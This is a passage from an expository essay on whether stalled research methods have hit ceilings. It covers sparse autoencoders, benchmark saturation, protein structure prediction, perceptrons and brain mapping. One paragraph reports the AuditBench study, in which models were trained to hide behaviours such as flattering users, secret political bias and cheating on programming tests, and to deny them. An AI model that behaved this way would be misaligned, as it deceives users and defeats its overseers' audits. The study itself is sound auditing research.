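Movva co-led both the method and the position paper, so independent comparisons would make the case stronger. Other researchers have begun to build on the method. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends it to account for other variables that researchers specify, and *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) adapts SAEs for statistical work in economics.

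SAEs have also helped researchers find faults in their own data. In the DeepMind project, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. Smith and colleagues corrected this and other formatting differences before training the probes they reported, so an SAE helped improve the data on which their linear probe scored nearly perfectly.

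Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar use in a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent's classifications often differed from the labels and were often correct. Three language models also classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority answer differed from the label in about a quarter of cases. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression.

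However, Kantamneni and colleagues later found that logistic regression could also point researchers to the bad labels. They still thought SAEs were quicker to use, because public tools already provide descriptions of the latents. A linear probe also finds only one direction for a task, while a list of latents might include a misleading pattern that is only the second or third most important.

Auditing a model for hidden behaviour tests Peng and colleagues' argument more directly, since the auditor doesn't know what to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and to avoid admitting it. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model through conversation, with or without an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about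 its hidden behaviour.

With conversation alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied opening texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58 percent. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave little benefit on any type of target model.

SAEs did help in one case, a model secretly biased against AI regulation. The investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 runs without a tool and 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose latents related to regulation and criticism of government. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes each.

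This result counts against the idea that SAEs have an advantage whenever the concept is unknown, but the investigator also used them poorly. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may narrow this gap.

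### Wins against strong baselines in 2026

The clearest recent win for SAEs is in matching mathematics across formal languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports matching items in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, with their counterparts in three other languages. SAE codes beat both dense vectors and direct text comparison in all three pairs. Their margin over dense vectors ranged from 0.034 for Isabelle to 0.303 for HOL Light, with 317 to 483 items per comparison.

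The advantage did not extend to ordinary programming languages, where comparing the text directly worked better than comparing SAE codes in all seven tests, by 0.013 to 0.067. Programs in related languages often share names and keywords, while proof languages can look very different, which may be why the more abstract SAE codes help with proofs.

SAEs also did well at recognising images unlike those a vision model was trained on. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) set each method's threshold to accept 95 percent of familiar images, then measured the share of unfamiliar images each method wrongly accepted. The SAE method had the lowest average of the methods compared, at 41 percent. It came second on AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, with 0.87.

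### How much a loss should count

A technique may lose on one task only because the task suits the other method. Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets cover many subjects, but all involve classifying texts with labelled examples. The results are good evidence that SAEs rarely improve this kind of classification, but much weaker evidence about hypothesis generation, where nobody has labels for the concept that matters.

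To show that SAEs have no practical use, researchers would need to find that they do worse than alternatives on tasks with different requirements, including tasks where SAEs should have an advantage. By early 2025, SAEs had done worse in tests of probing, steering and removing dangerous knowledge from models. Smith and colleagues thought that no single result justified a large change of mind, but the shortage of convincing wins helped persuade the group to reduce its work on SAEs. However, SAEs have done better than alternatives in hypothesis generation and proof matching.

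Losses that persist after repeated fixes are stronger evidence of a ceiling, because each failed fix removes a possible explanation. Suppose researchers think a gap is equally likely to come from a ceiling or from a correctable fault. If the fault were correctable, each new fix would have a one-in-three chance of closing the gap, and four independent fixes would all fail with a probability of (2/3)⁴, or about 20 percent. If there were a ceiling, all four would certainly fail. Four failures would therefore move the odds from even to about five to one in favour of a ceiling.

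Real fixes are rarely so independent. Most of the eight SAE designs aimed at a better balance between sparsity and reconstruction error, so their failure to improve probing is much weaker evidence than eight independent failures would be. DeepMind's additional training on chat data targeted the problem more directly and closed half the gap, so part of the problem was a stall caused by missing data.

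*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) made another direct attempt, changing how SAEs are trained with the aim of making them less dependent on accidental patterns. It reports substantially better probing on unfamiliar data, but probes on the original activations still did better.

The gap also appears when researchers know exactly which features are present, so bad labels can't explain it. On SynthSAEBench's artificial data, linear probes reached an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. For images, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports 0.998 for a linear classifier and 0.897 for the best combination of SAE latents, although the two methods received different amounts of labelled information.

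These results make it fairly likely that probing with current SAE designs has reached its ceiling when labels are plentiful. Part of the reason is that a linear probe can be fitted to any direction for the concept, whereas an SAE's dictionary is fixed before anyone has named the concept. A better SAE could narrow that gap, but a researcher who already has the labels would have little reason to wait for one.

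## When benchmark scores stop rising

A benchmark is a shared test with fixed tasks and a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems over time. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, distinguish two ways its top scores can level off. In stagnation, the best systems score so similarly that the benchmark can't separate them. In saturation, their scores are also close to the highest the benchmark allows. Systems stuck at 40 percent might still gain up to 60 points, so stagnation alone doesn't show whether the technique, the benchmark or something else is holding them back.

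### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure how tightly the top scores cluster. They take the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, written as fractions, and the number of test questions, n. The standard error of a score s is

SE = √(s(1 − s)/√n)

The usual formula divides by n. They divide by √n because some benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions, and the usual formula would give these such small errors that they would hardly ever count as saturated. The rest of the calculation is

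R = (s₁ − s₅)/√(SE₁² + SE₅²)

index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows.

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, the best system scores 92 percent and the fifth-best scores 90 percent. The standard errors are 2.7 and 3.0 points, so the error bars overlap, and the combined error is 4.0 points. The 2-point gap is about half the combined error, which gives an index of 0.78. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more high, and 0.9 or more very high. With the usual formula, the combined error would be only 0.4 points, and the same gap would be a clear difference.

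Of the study's 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 had a high or very high index, 14 of them very high. These counts depend heavily on the choice of √n. When the researchers used n instead, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five categories, although the ranking changed little (rank correlation 0.92). The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are most crowded at the top than of how many are saturated.

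The formula also does not include the benchmark's maximum score. If the two systems in the example had scored 32 and 30 percent, the index would have been 0.91, higher than before, because the standard error is larger for scores nearer to 50 percent. A high index therefore shows that the top systems are hard to tell apart, and researchers have to check separately whether those systems are near the maximum. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that some high values may reflect stagnation.

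Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 55 percent had a high index, compared with 43 percent of those released in the past two years, a difference that could be due to chance. Benchmarks with more questions had a lower index, but this is partly built into the measure, since having more questions reduces the error. Private test questions made no visible difference, though only four benchmarks had them.

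### Errors in the answer key

Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks, including errors in the answer key, ambiguous questions and overlap with training data. Errors in the answer key lower the real maximum score. If 6 percent of the key is wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 94 percent. The benchmark would be saturated at that score, even though there would appear to be 6 points left to gain.

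Errors in the answer key also shrink the differences between systems. If 6 percent of the key is wrong, two systems that answer 90 and 80 percent of questions correctly would score about 84.6 and 75.2 percent, ignoring the few wrong answers that happen to match the key. A system can score above 94 percent only by reproducing some of the errors, so such a score would be a warning that it may have seen the key during training or learned the habits of the people who wrote it.

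Researchers can estimate the highest score a benchmark allows by rechecking a random sample of its answers. On the collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences described earlier, a perfect classifier would score only about 75 percent if the three language models were right about every label they disputed.

Programming benchmarks grade solutions with automatic tests instead of an answer key. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's findings on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software problems. OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions, which made scores too low. It also found that scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the relevant code in training, which made them too high. Because of these faults, the level at which scores flatten is a poor guide to how well the models can program.

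### Reported gains in a flat field

A field can also report steady progress while its best results stay the same. In ad hoc retrieval, a system ranks the documents in a fixed collection by their relevance to a new query. *Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) compared results reported on shared collections since 1998. The group's shorter account, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, describes finding 108 papers in a search of two major conferences. Many of the papers claimed significant improvements, but the scores showed no upward trend over the decade.

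The usual score was mean average precision, which is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the ranking. On one collection, a free search system called Terrier scored 0.248. Only four of the results published after Terrier's release in 2005 were higher.

Weak baselines explain how so many reported improvements could produce no overall progress. Suppose one paper raises a score from 0.20 to 0.22, and the next makes the same gain from 0.20 with a different idea. Both gains may be statistically significant, but neither shows that the idea would help a system that already scores 0.25, or that the two ideas work together. The problem was harder to notice because the 108 papers used 83 different versions of the test collections.

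The same survey did find continuing improvement on a web-search task called topic distillation, which makes the flat result more credible because it shows that the method could detect progress. But the flat result doesn't show that ad hoc retrieval had reached a ceiling. Most experiments started below the best known systems, so few tested whether those systems could be improved. In 2018, Lin wrote that researchers in the field still commonly compared their results with hand-picked weak ones.

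Metric learning had a similar problem. Researchers in this field train a network to place similar images close together, so that it can find pictures of the same kind of bird or car. New training objectives seemed to bring rapid progress, and many papers reported more than twice the accuracy of the contrastive loss, an objective from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) compared old and new objectives under equal conditions. They gave each objective the same network and 50 rounds of automatic tuning on data separate from the test set, then averaged ten training runs with the best settings.

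The table gives the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour was of the same kind:

| Dataset | Before training on the task | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best of 12 newer methods (2016–2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 51.1 | 68.1 | 67.7 |
| Cars | 46.9 | 81.8 | 85.5 |
| Online products | 50.7 | 73.1 | 76.2 |

The old method scored higher on the bird dataset and 3 to 4 points lower on the others. So there had been some real progress, but only a small fraction of what the papers had claimed.

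Much of the apparent gain came from comparing new methods with poor versions of old ones. One influential implementation trained on only half as many pairs as there were images in a batch, so a batch of 32 images supplied 16 of the 496 possible pairs. Later papers copied its low scores instead of running the baseline themselves. Some also used a stronger network than the methods they were compared with. On bird images, the network in one widely cited paper scored 48.7 percent before any training on the task, while the network used for the competing results scored 41.1 percent. Most papers also had no validation set, so researchers chose settings by their test scores, which inflated the results further.

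After Musgrave and colleagues removed these advantages, changing the training objective made little difference. This suggests a limit on what new objectives could add in this setup, but not on metric learning as a whole. Before any training on the task, switching the network alone changed accuracy on cars by up to 13 points.

### Two plateaus in protein structure prediction

Weak baselines are less of a problem when every group takes the same unseen test. One such test is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), held every two years since 1994, in which researchers predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from their amino-acid sequences. The organisers collect proteins whose structures are not yet public, and the assessors don't know which group made which prediction.

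The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the experimental one and calculate the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their correct positions. The score is the average of the four percentages. A score of about 20 is little better than random, a score of 50 means the overall shape is right, and a score above 95 means the prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data.

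*The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) reports that overall progress largely stopped between the tests of 2002 and 2016. In 2018 the best scores on hard proteins rose from around 40 to over 60. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold2 reached a median score of 92.4 across all its predictions. Even on the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the next-best predictions scored below 60.

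Before 2018, the leading approach to predicting a protein's structure was to find a related protein of known structure and use it as a template. Better search tools found ever more distant relatives, but this did little for proteins with no detectable relative of known structure. Methods based on physical forces worked for some small proteins but did not scale to larger ones. By 2016, both approaches had gone about as far as they could on hard targets.

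A different use of related proteins ended the plateau. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so correlated mutations across many related sequences can show which parts of a protein are in contact. Researchers had considered this since the first CASP, but they analysed the amino acids two at a time and could not separate direct contacts from indirect links. From about 2010, new methods analysed all the pairs together, and by 2017 deep learning could also estimate the distances between amino acids. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019) attributes the progress of 2018 to these predicted distances.

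Contact prediction had been improving before the jump in 2018. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* reports that, among the long-range contacts the best predictor ranked highest, the share that were correct rose from 26.7 percent in 2014 to 74.4 percent in 2018. In 2020 it was 75.1 percent, so anyone who followed only this measure would have seen a plateau in the year of the largest breakthrough. DeepMind trained the whole AlphaFold2 network, from sequence to structure, to make the final structure accurate, so it did not depend on improving contact prediction as a separate step.

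The jump in scores was so sudden that it raised suspicions of cheating. Lupas and colleagues could check, because they had spent almost a decade failing to work out one protein's structure from their own X-ray data. AlphaFold2's prediction was accurate enough for them to solve the structure, which nobody could have leaked because it was still unknown.

Scores on single proteins have since flattened again. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report a small improvement in 2022 and almost none in 2024. They think most predictions now agree with experiments about as closely as experimental uncertainty allows. The number of poor predictions is still falling while the top scores stay the same, which fits that explanation. Some predictions have helped researchers correct minor errors in experimental structures.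 This plateau is therefore probably saturation, unlike the first, which was stagnation, even though both were measured with the same test and score.

Predictions for RNA, a related kind of molecule, also failed to improve between 2022 and 2024, but their scores were poor. Deep learning did no better than traditional methods. The most likely reason is that researchers have far fewer known RNA structures to train on, so the technique may have stalled only for lack of data.

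### Low scores on a hard benchmark

FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. When its hardest part, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best AI system scored about 5 percent. In September 2026, the technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI system had solved before (*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*). QbitAI also reported that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

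The score of 5 percent showed how hard the problems were for the systems of 2025, but not what later systems could do. Scores near the bottom of a benchmark can also stay flat during real progress, just as scores near the top can. A system that improves from understanding a tenth of a problem to understanding half of it still scores zero on that problem until it can produce the full answer.

### Whether SAE benchmarks can show a plateau

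Protein researchers can compare a prediction with an experimental structure. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders have no list of the concepts a language model really uses, so they rely on indirect measures. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, brought eight of these together:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the language model still predicts text well when the SAE's output replaces its activations |
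| Automated interpretability | Whether a description of a latent predicts when it activates |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents can identify a known concept |
| Feature absorption | Whether a general latent, such as one for words starting with S, fails on words that a more specific latent has taken over |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact and leave related facts alone |
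| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of one subject but not others |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether switching off a few latents stops a classifier from using an irrelevant clue, such as gender when it predicts profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether switching off the latents for one category damages only the classifier for that category |

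Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of seven designs. The original ReLU design did worse than the others on five of the eight measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries, did best on five measures when 40 to 200 latents were active, although they reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs led by 30 to 40 percent on some measures, including absorption and SCR, but the SCR advantage did not appear in Pythia-160M, a smaller language model. Sparse probing scores differed little between designs.

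Whether progress seems to continue depends on the measure. As Karvonen and colleagues widened the dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, reconstruction and interpretability generally improved, but scores on absorption and SCR got worse for most designs. They suspect that wide dictionaries split general concepts into fragments. But they trained all widths on the same amount of text, so undertraining could explain part of the decline.

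*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six of SAEBench's measures, including a newer version of sparse probing. Chanin first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. On the original probing test with one latent, two SAEs would have to differ by at least 0.035 for a single comparison to be reliable. The gap between trained and partly random SAEs on this kind of test, described earlier, was smaller, at 0.03. If each new design brought a real gain of 0.01, a single comparison could reliably detect the total gain only after four designs.

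SCR and TPP had worse problems. When Chanin switched off 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on, which would rank an untrained SAE above a trained one. Chanin also tested the measures on artificial data with known features, using 35 trained SAEs and one perfect SAE built from the true features. At the standard setting, 11 of the trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one on SCR, and TPP scores had almost no relation to how well an SAE recovered the features. These two measures contributed to Matryoshka's five wins, so its lead is less certain than SAEBench suggested.

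Sparse probing tracked the recovery of true features, but it could saturate early. In one version with 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99, even though the average similarity between their latents and the true features ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect. A researcher looking only at the probing score would have concluded that the SAEs had no room to improve.

Small differences between designs were the hardest to detect. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each and compared them on 34 scores. Only seven scores separated the variants reliably, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different variant scored highest in each of the three training runs. This test covered one layer of one language model, but researchers make this kind of comparison when they propose a modest improvement. SAEBench can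 therefore show large differences between designs, but most of its scores would look flat or random during a series of small gains.

More data can make a measure more precise. The newer probing test, based on Kantamneni and colleagues' work, uses 113 datasets instead of five and tunes its classifiers more carefully. The smallest difference the test can reliably detect with one latent fell from 0.035 to 0.004. The lack of a clear trend across the eight SAE designs they compared is therefore more informative than a flat score on the original test, because a large improvement would probably have been visible.

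A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (Olah and Jermyn, 2024) warns against claiming that a metric represents some property of interest and then measuring it rigorously without checking the claim. It gives an example from their own team at Anthropic, where summary statistics made a new training penalty for SAEs look promising, but researchers inspected the features and found that the statistics were misleading.

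Olah and Jermyn recommend returning often to individual examples and looking for patterns too detailed to be accidents of measurement. They acknowledge that people can easily fool themselves this way too, as with some saliency maps. Inspection is also slow, and two people may disagree about what a latent represents. It can expose a misleading metric but cannot easily show whether this year's SAEs are a few percent better than last year's.

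## Techniques that lacked an algorithm, computing power or instruments

Scores on a sound benchmark can also go flat because a technique still lacks something it needs. Protein structure prediction, for example, hardly improved for more than a decade before researchers learned to extract reliable contacts from related sequences. Neural networks stalled twice, first because they lacked a training algorithm and later because they lacked several things at once. Many researchers believed that a mathematical proof had shown the first stall to be a ceiling.

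### A task that one layer cannot do

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1958. Its detectors each cover a few points of an input grid and output 1 or 0. An output unit multiplies each detector's output by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. Training changes the weights and the threshold but not the detectors. Rosenblatt showed that if any setting of the weights solves a task, his training rule will find one in a finite number of steps.

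For some tasks, no such setting exists. The simplest is exclusive-or, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose each detector covers one input. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t, the four possible cases require:

- neither input on: 0 ≤ t
- only the first on: w₁ > t
- only the second on: w₂ > t
- both on: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last line. More data or a faster computer would not help, because no correct weights exist.

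Adding one hidden unit, which sits between the inputs and the output, solves the problem. In the example Olazaran (1991) gives in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, the hidden unit receives both inputs with weight 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it turns on only when both inputs are on. The output unit receives each input with weight 1 and the hidden unit's output with weight −2, and its threshold is 0.5.

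| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what they guessed

Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, proved much more general results about which patterns a perceptron can recognise if each detector covers only a small part of the retina. Without that restriction, a perceptron could recognise any pattern, because a single detector covering the whole retina could compute the answer by itself.

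One of Minsky and Papert's patterns was parity, or whether the number of active points is odd. With two points, parity is the same as exclusive-or. They proved that computing parity requires at least one detector connected to every point on the retina, however large the retina is. Rosenblatt's Mark I machine had 400 input points and at most 40 connections per detector, so no weights could have made it compute the parity of its whole retina.

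Another was connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. Minsky and Papert drew a long figure in two pieces. Changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both leaves two pieces again. If every detector is confined to a small circle, none covers both ends, so the effects of the two changes add up. The figure is connected when exactly one end has changed, which is exclusive-or again, and the same four inequalities rule it out. Detectors that pick up scattered points fare little better, because on a grid of 100 by 100 points each would have to cover many hundreds.

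Even when the right weights exist, they can be impractical. For some patterns, the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest grows faster than exponentially with the number of points, and the training time can too. Rosenblatt's guarantee that training will eventually succeed is then of little use.

Minsky and Papert said much less about networks with several trainable layers. In a passage from the book on the quotation site Quotewise, they note that if the order (the largest number of points any detector depends on) is limited at every layer, a network without loops can recognise only patterns of limited order. But this limit rises quickly with depth. If each detector has 40 connections to the layer below, one in the second layer can depend on up to 1,600 points, four times as many as the Mark I had. According to another excerpt on Quotewise, a universal computer could consist entirely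 of threshold units, so Minsky knew that larger networks of such units could compute what a perceptron could not.

Nobody yet knew whether multilayer perceptrons could be trained. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and said that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important research problem. Many readers nevertheless thought their book had ruled out all neural networks. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, called this reading almost inevitable in a field where researchers wanted universal mechanisms, even though more than half of the book described things that perceptrons could do.

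### How far the book caused the decline

Neural network research shrank in the late 1960s. The dates in Olazaran's history, which draws on interviews with many of the people involved, do not fit well with the popular view that *Perceptrons* was to blame. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins had already used exclusive-or to explain the weakness of single-layer networks. Hawkins added that more layers would remove this weakness, but that nobody had a general way to train multilayer networks. In 1962, Rosenblatt included the training of the earlier connections in a list of 15 open problems.

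Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University worked on the same problem and, in Widrow's words, "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Around 1965 the group turned to adaptive filters, which adjust themselves to remove interference from a signal. The group's rule for training a single unit worked so well in these filters that engineers later built it into modems and telephone echo cancellers. At about the same time, a group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up on neural networks as its funding ran out, and began building a robot. Two of the three groups that Olazaran follows had left the field before the book appeared.

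Rosenblatt carried on without large grants. His main funder was the US Office of Naval Research. Marvin Denicoff, who worked there, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before 1969. American science funding had grown more slowly from about 1965, and military agencies increasingly wanted applications. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

The book still mattered. Many of its arguments had circulated for years before publication, and by 1969 few people were left to answer them. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block did reply in 1970, arguing that the single-layer machine was only a first step and that people can't judge parity or connectedness at a glance either.

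In *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) attributes the pessimistic reading of the proofs to the rise of symbolic AI, the approach of programming computers to manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Researchers in that field were gaining money and authority at the time.

Olazaran works in a tradition of sociology that treats technical superiority as the result of settling a controversy, never as its cause, yet the interviews describe a technical obstacle as well as a social one. The interviews date from 1989, when the missing algorithm was already famous, so they may exaggerate how clearly people had recognised the gap. But Hawkins, Rosenblatt and Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute had all described the gap in print by 1965. It seems most likely that the lack of an algorithm drove researchers out, while the book and a better-funded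 rival discouraged others from replacing them.

### The training algorithm

The output of a threshold unit jumps from 0 to 1, so a small change to a weight in an earlier layer usually leaves the final output exactly as it was. The result gives no clue about whether the change was in the right direction. Backpropagation, the algorithm that revived the field, uses a smooth curve in place of the jump, such as

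y = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

where s is the unit's total and y is its output. A small change to any weight then has a small effect on the error, and the chain rule of calculus gives that effect as a product of slopes.

Suppose both inputs to the exclusive-or network are on, so the output should be 0, but it is 0.6. If the error is half the squared difference, its slope with respect to the output is 0.6. The output unit's curve has a slope of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The hidden unit's weight to the output is −2, and if the hidden unit's own output is 0.5, its curve has a slope of 0.25. The effect of a weight from an active input to the hidden unit is therefore

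0.6 × 0.24 × (−2) × 0.25 × 1 = −0.072

Raising that weight by 0.1 would lower the error by about 0.007, so the algorithm raises it slightly. It calculates how the error changes with each weight, using a single backward pass through the network for all of them, and then repeats the process on the next example.

The University of Washington's *History of Neural Networks Research* credits backpropagation to Werbos in 1974, Parker in 1985, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams in 1986. Only the 1986 work made it widely known, so the stall continued for about 12 years after the algorithm was first found. So few people were working on neural networks that hardly anyone was looking for a way to train them.

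Papert argued that the influential neural network demonstrations of the 1980s all ran on small computers and could easily have been done in 1970. One network from 1986, for example, learned exclusive-or in 2,232 training steps. If he was right, a lack of computing power had not delayed the first revival of neural networks. Papert credited the revival largely to cultural trends and warned that networks would scale badly. His warning was reasonable when all the evidence came from toy problems, but it proved wrong.

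The theorems in *Perceptrons* are still true, but they apply to machines with fixed, local detectors and one layer of trainable weights. Backpropagation trains the detectors as well. It did not come with the general convergence theorem that Minsky and Papert had thought might exist, since it can settle on weights far from the best, but researchers accepted it because it worked.

An impossibility proof applies only to methods that meet its assumptions, so researchers looking for a way around it can start with those assumptions. For example, Bricken and colleagues' argument against forcing a language model's neurons to be sparse depends on the loss used in training, so it may not hold for a different loss.

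### From the 1990s to 2012

Even with backpropagation, neural networks lost their lead in the 1990s and 2000s. Support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest gap, did better on many classification tasks, and most speech recognisers used Gaussian mixture models, which describe each sound as a blend of bell curves. Networks with many layers remained hard to train, and *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) notes that some starting weights gave much worse results than others.

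Two results changed most researchers' minds. In 2011 Seide, Li and Yu at Microsoft tested a deep network (one with many layers) on recorded telephone conversations. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton at the University of Toronto entered deep networks in the ImageNet contest, where a system gets five guesses to name the main object in a photograph.

| Test | Error of rival method | Error of deep network | Share of errors removed |
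|---|---|---|---|
| Words in telephone conversations | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Objects in ImageNet photographs | 26.2% | 16.4% | 37% |

Data alone can't explain these gaps, because the rival methods had the same training data: 309 hours of speech in one case and 1.2 million labelled photographs in the other. The 16.4 percent comes from averaging the predictions of five networks. The winning entry reached 15.3 percent by adding two networks that had also learned from extra photographs. A more elaborate Gaussian mixture system with 2,000 hours of speech reached an error of 18.6 percent, so the older technique was still improving, but it needed over six times as much data to match the speech network. The ImageNet network may still have needed a large data set to succeed, since a network with 60 million weights can easily memorise a small data set.

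Graphics processors, chips designed to draw images for video games, can do many simple calculations at once. A faster chip makes more training runs practical, though it doesn't change the result of any given run. The ImageNet network took five to six days to train on two of these chips. At a tenth of that speed, one run would have taken about two months, and finding good settings takes many runs. *Representation Learning* (2012) describes reports that deep networks could learn well from labelled data alone if trained for long enough, and asks why nobody had discovered this earlier. One plausible answer is that earlier computers were too slow to train them for that long.

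The training methods had changed too. Krizhevsky and colleagues replaced the smooth curve with ReLU, the same rule that the early sparse autoencoders used. In a test on smaller images, this made training about six times as fast. A computer six times as fast would have saved the same amount of time, so it is hard to separate the contribution of algorithms from that of hardware. *Representation Learning* also lists careful starting weights, artificially altered copies of the training images, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. It leaves the question of which elements mattered most to future work.

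The evidence suggests that neural networks stalled because they lacked several inputs rather than one. A researcher who used a larger data set in 1995 but changed nothing else might have seen little improvement and concluded that neural networks had reached their ceiling.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) generalises from cases like this. A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even though it is no better than the alternatives. Ideas that don't suit them can look like failures, which may delay progress for years. Hooker expects the problem to get worse as manufacturers build chips for particular kinds of calculation, which makes it more expensive to work on ideas that need other kinds.

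*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to generative AI. The success of graphics processors concentrated effort on deep learning, which then progressed faster. Chips designed for transformers, the standard architecture for language models, could do the same for transformers while researchers neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which produces text by gradually refining a noisy draft.

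Researchers with a promising method that suits existing hardware poorly can also influence what hardware becomes available. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms and software for new kinds of chip before they are widely available, because a method that would benefit from a chip helps to create a market for it.

The hardware lottery is also too easy an excuse. Supporters of any failed method can say that it would have won on a different machine, and nobody can refute the claim until someone builds that machine. Researchers can check by comparing the method with its rival at a size where both can run, giving the slower one as much time as it needs. If the failed method reaches a lower error for the same number of arithmetic operations, hardware may be holding it back. If it does worse even with unlimited time, a better-suited chip would speed it up without improving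 its results.

### Wiring diagrams of brains

A missing instrument can stop progress for even longer. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a wiring diagram of the 302-neuron nervous system of a tiny worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*. They had cut worms into very thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope and followed each neuron from one photograph to the next by hand, which took more than a decade. Nobody completed a diagram of a much larger adult brain for another 38 years.

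The method still worked, but it took too much labour. The fruit fly in the later diagram has 139,255 neurons, about 460 times as many as the worm. At the worm team's pace, tracing them would have taken more than 4,600 years, even if each one were as simple as a worm neuron.

Several inputs for mapping the fly brain arrived within a few years of each other. *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology* describes an electron microscope that imaged the whole fly brain in 2018 and a neural network that learned to find synapses, the connections between neurons, in 2021. The network's developers put the accuracy of the connections at about 95 percent, with links of fewer than five synapses filtered out. *Mapping the mind of a fly* (Pipkin, 2020) describes a partial wiring diagram from 2020 with over 25,000 neurons and 20 million synapses.

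The complete diagram followed in October 2024. According to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, deep learning traced the neurons automatically and people then corrected its mistakes. The revival of neural networks thus gave brain mapping much of what it had lacked.

In 2025 *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, by Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, presented a reconstruction of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain. Wang and colleagues estimated that this volume contains about 60,000 excitatory neurons (those that make other neurons more active) and 500 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue, researchers recorded how neurons in it responded to videos, so they can compare how a neuron responds with how it is connected.

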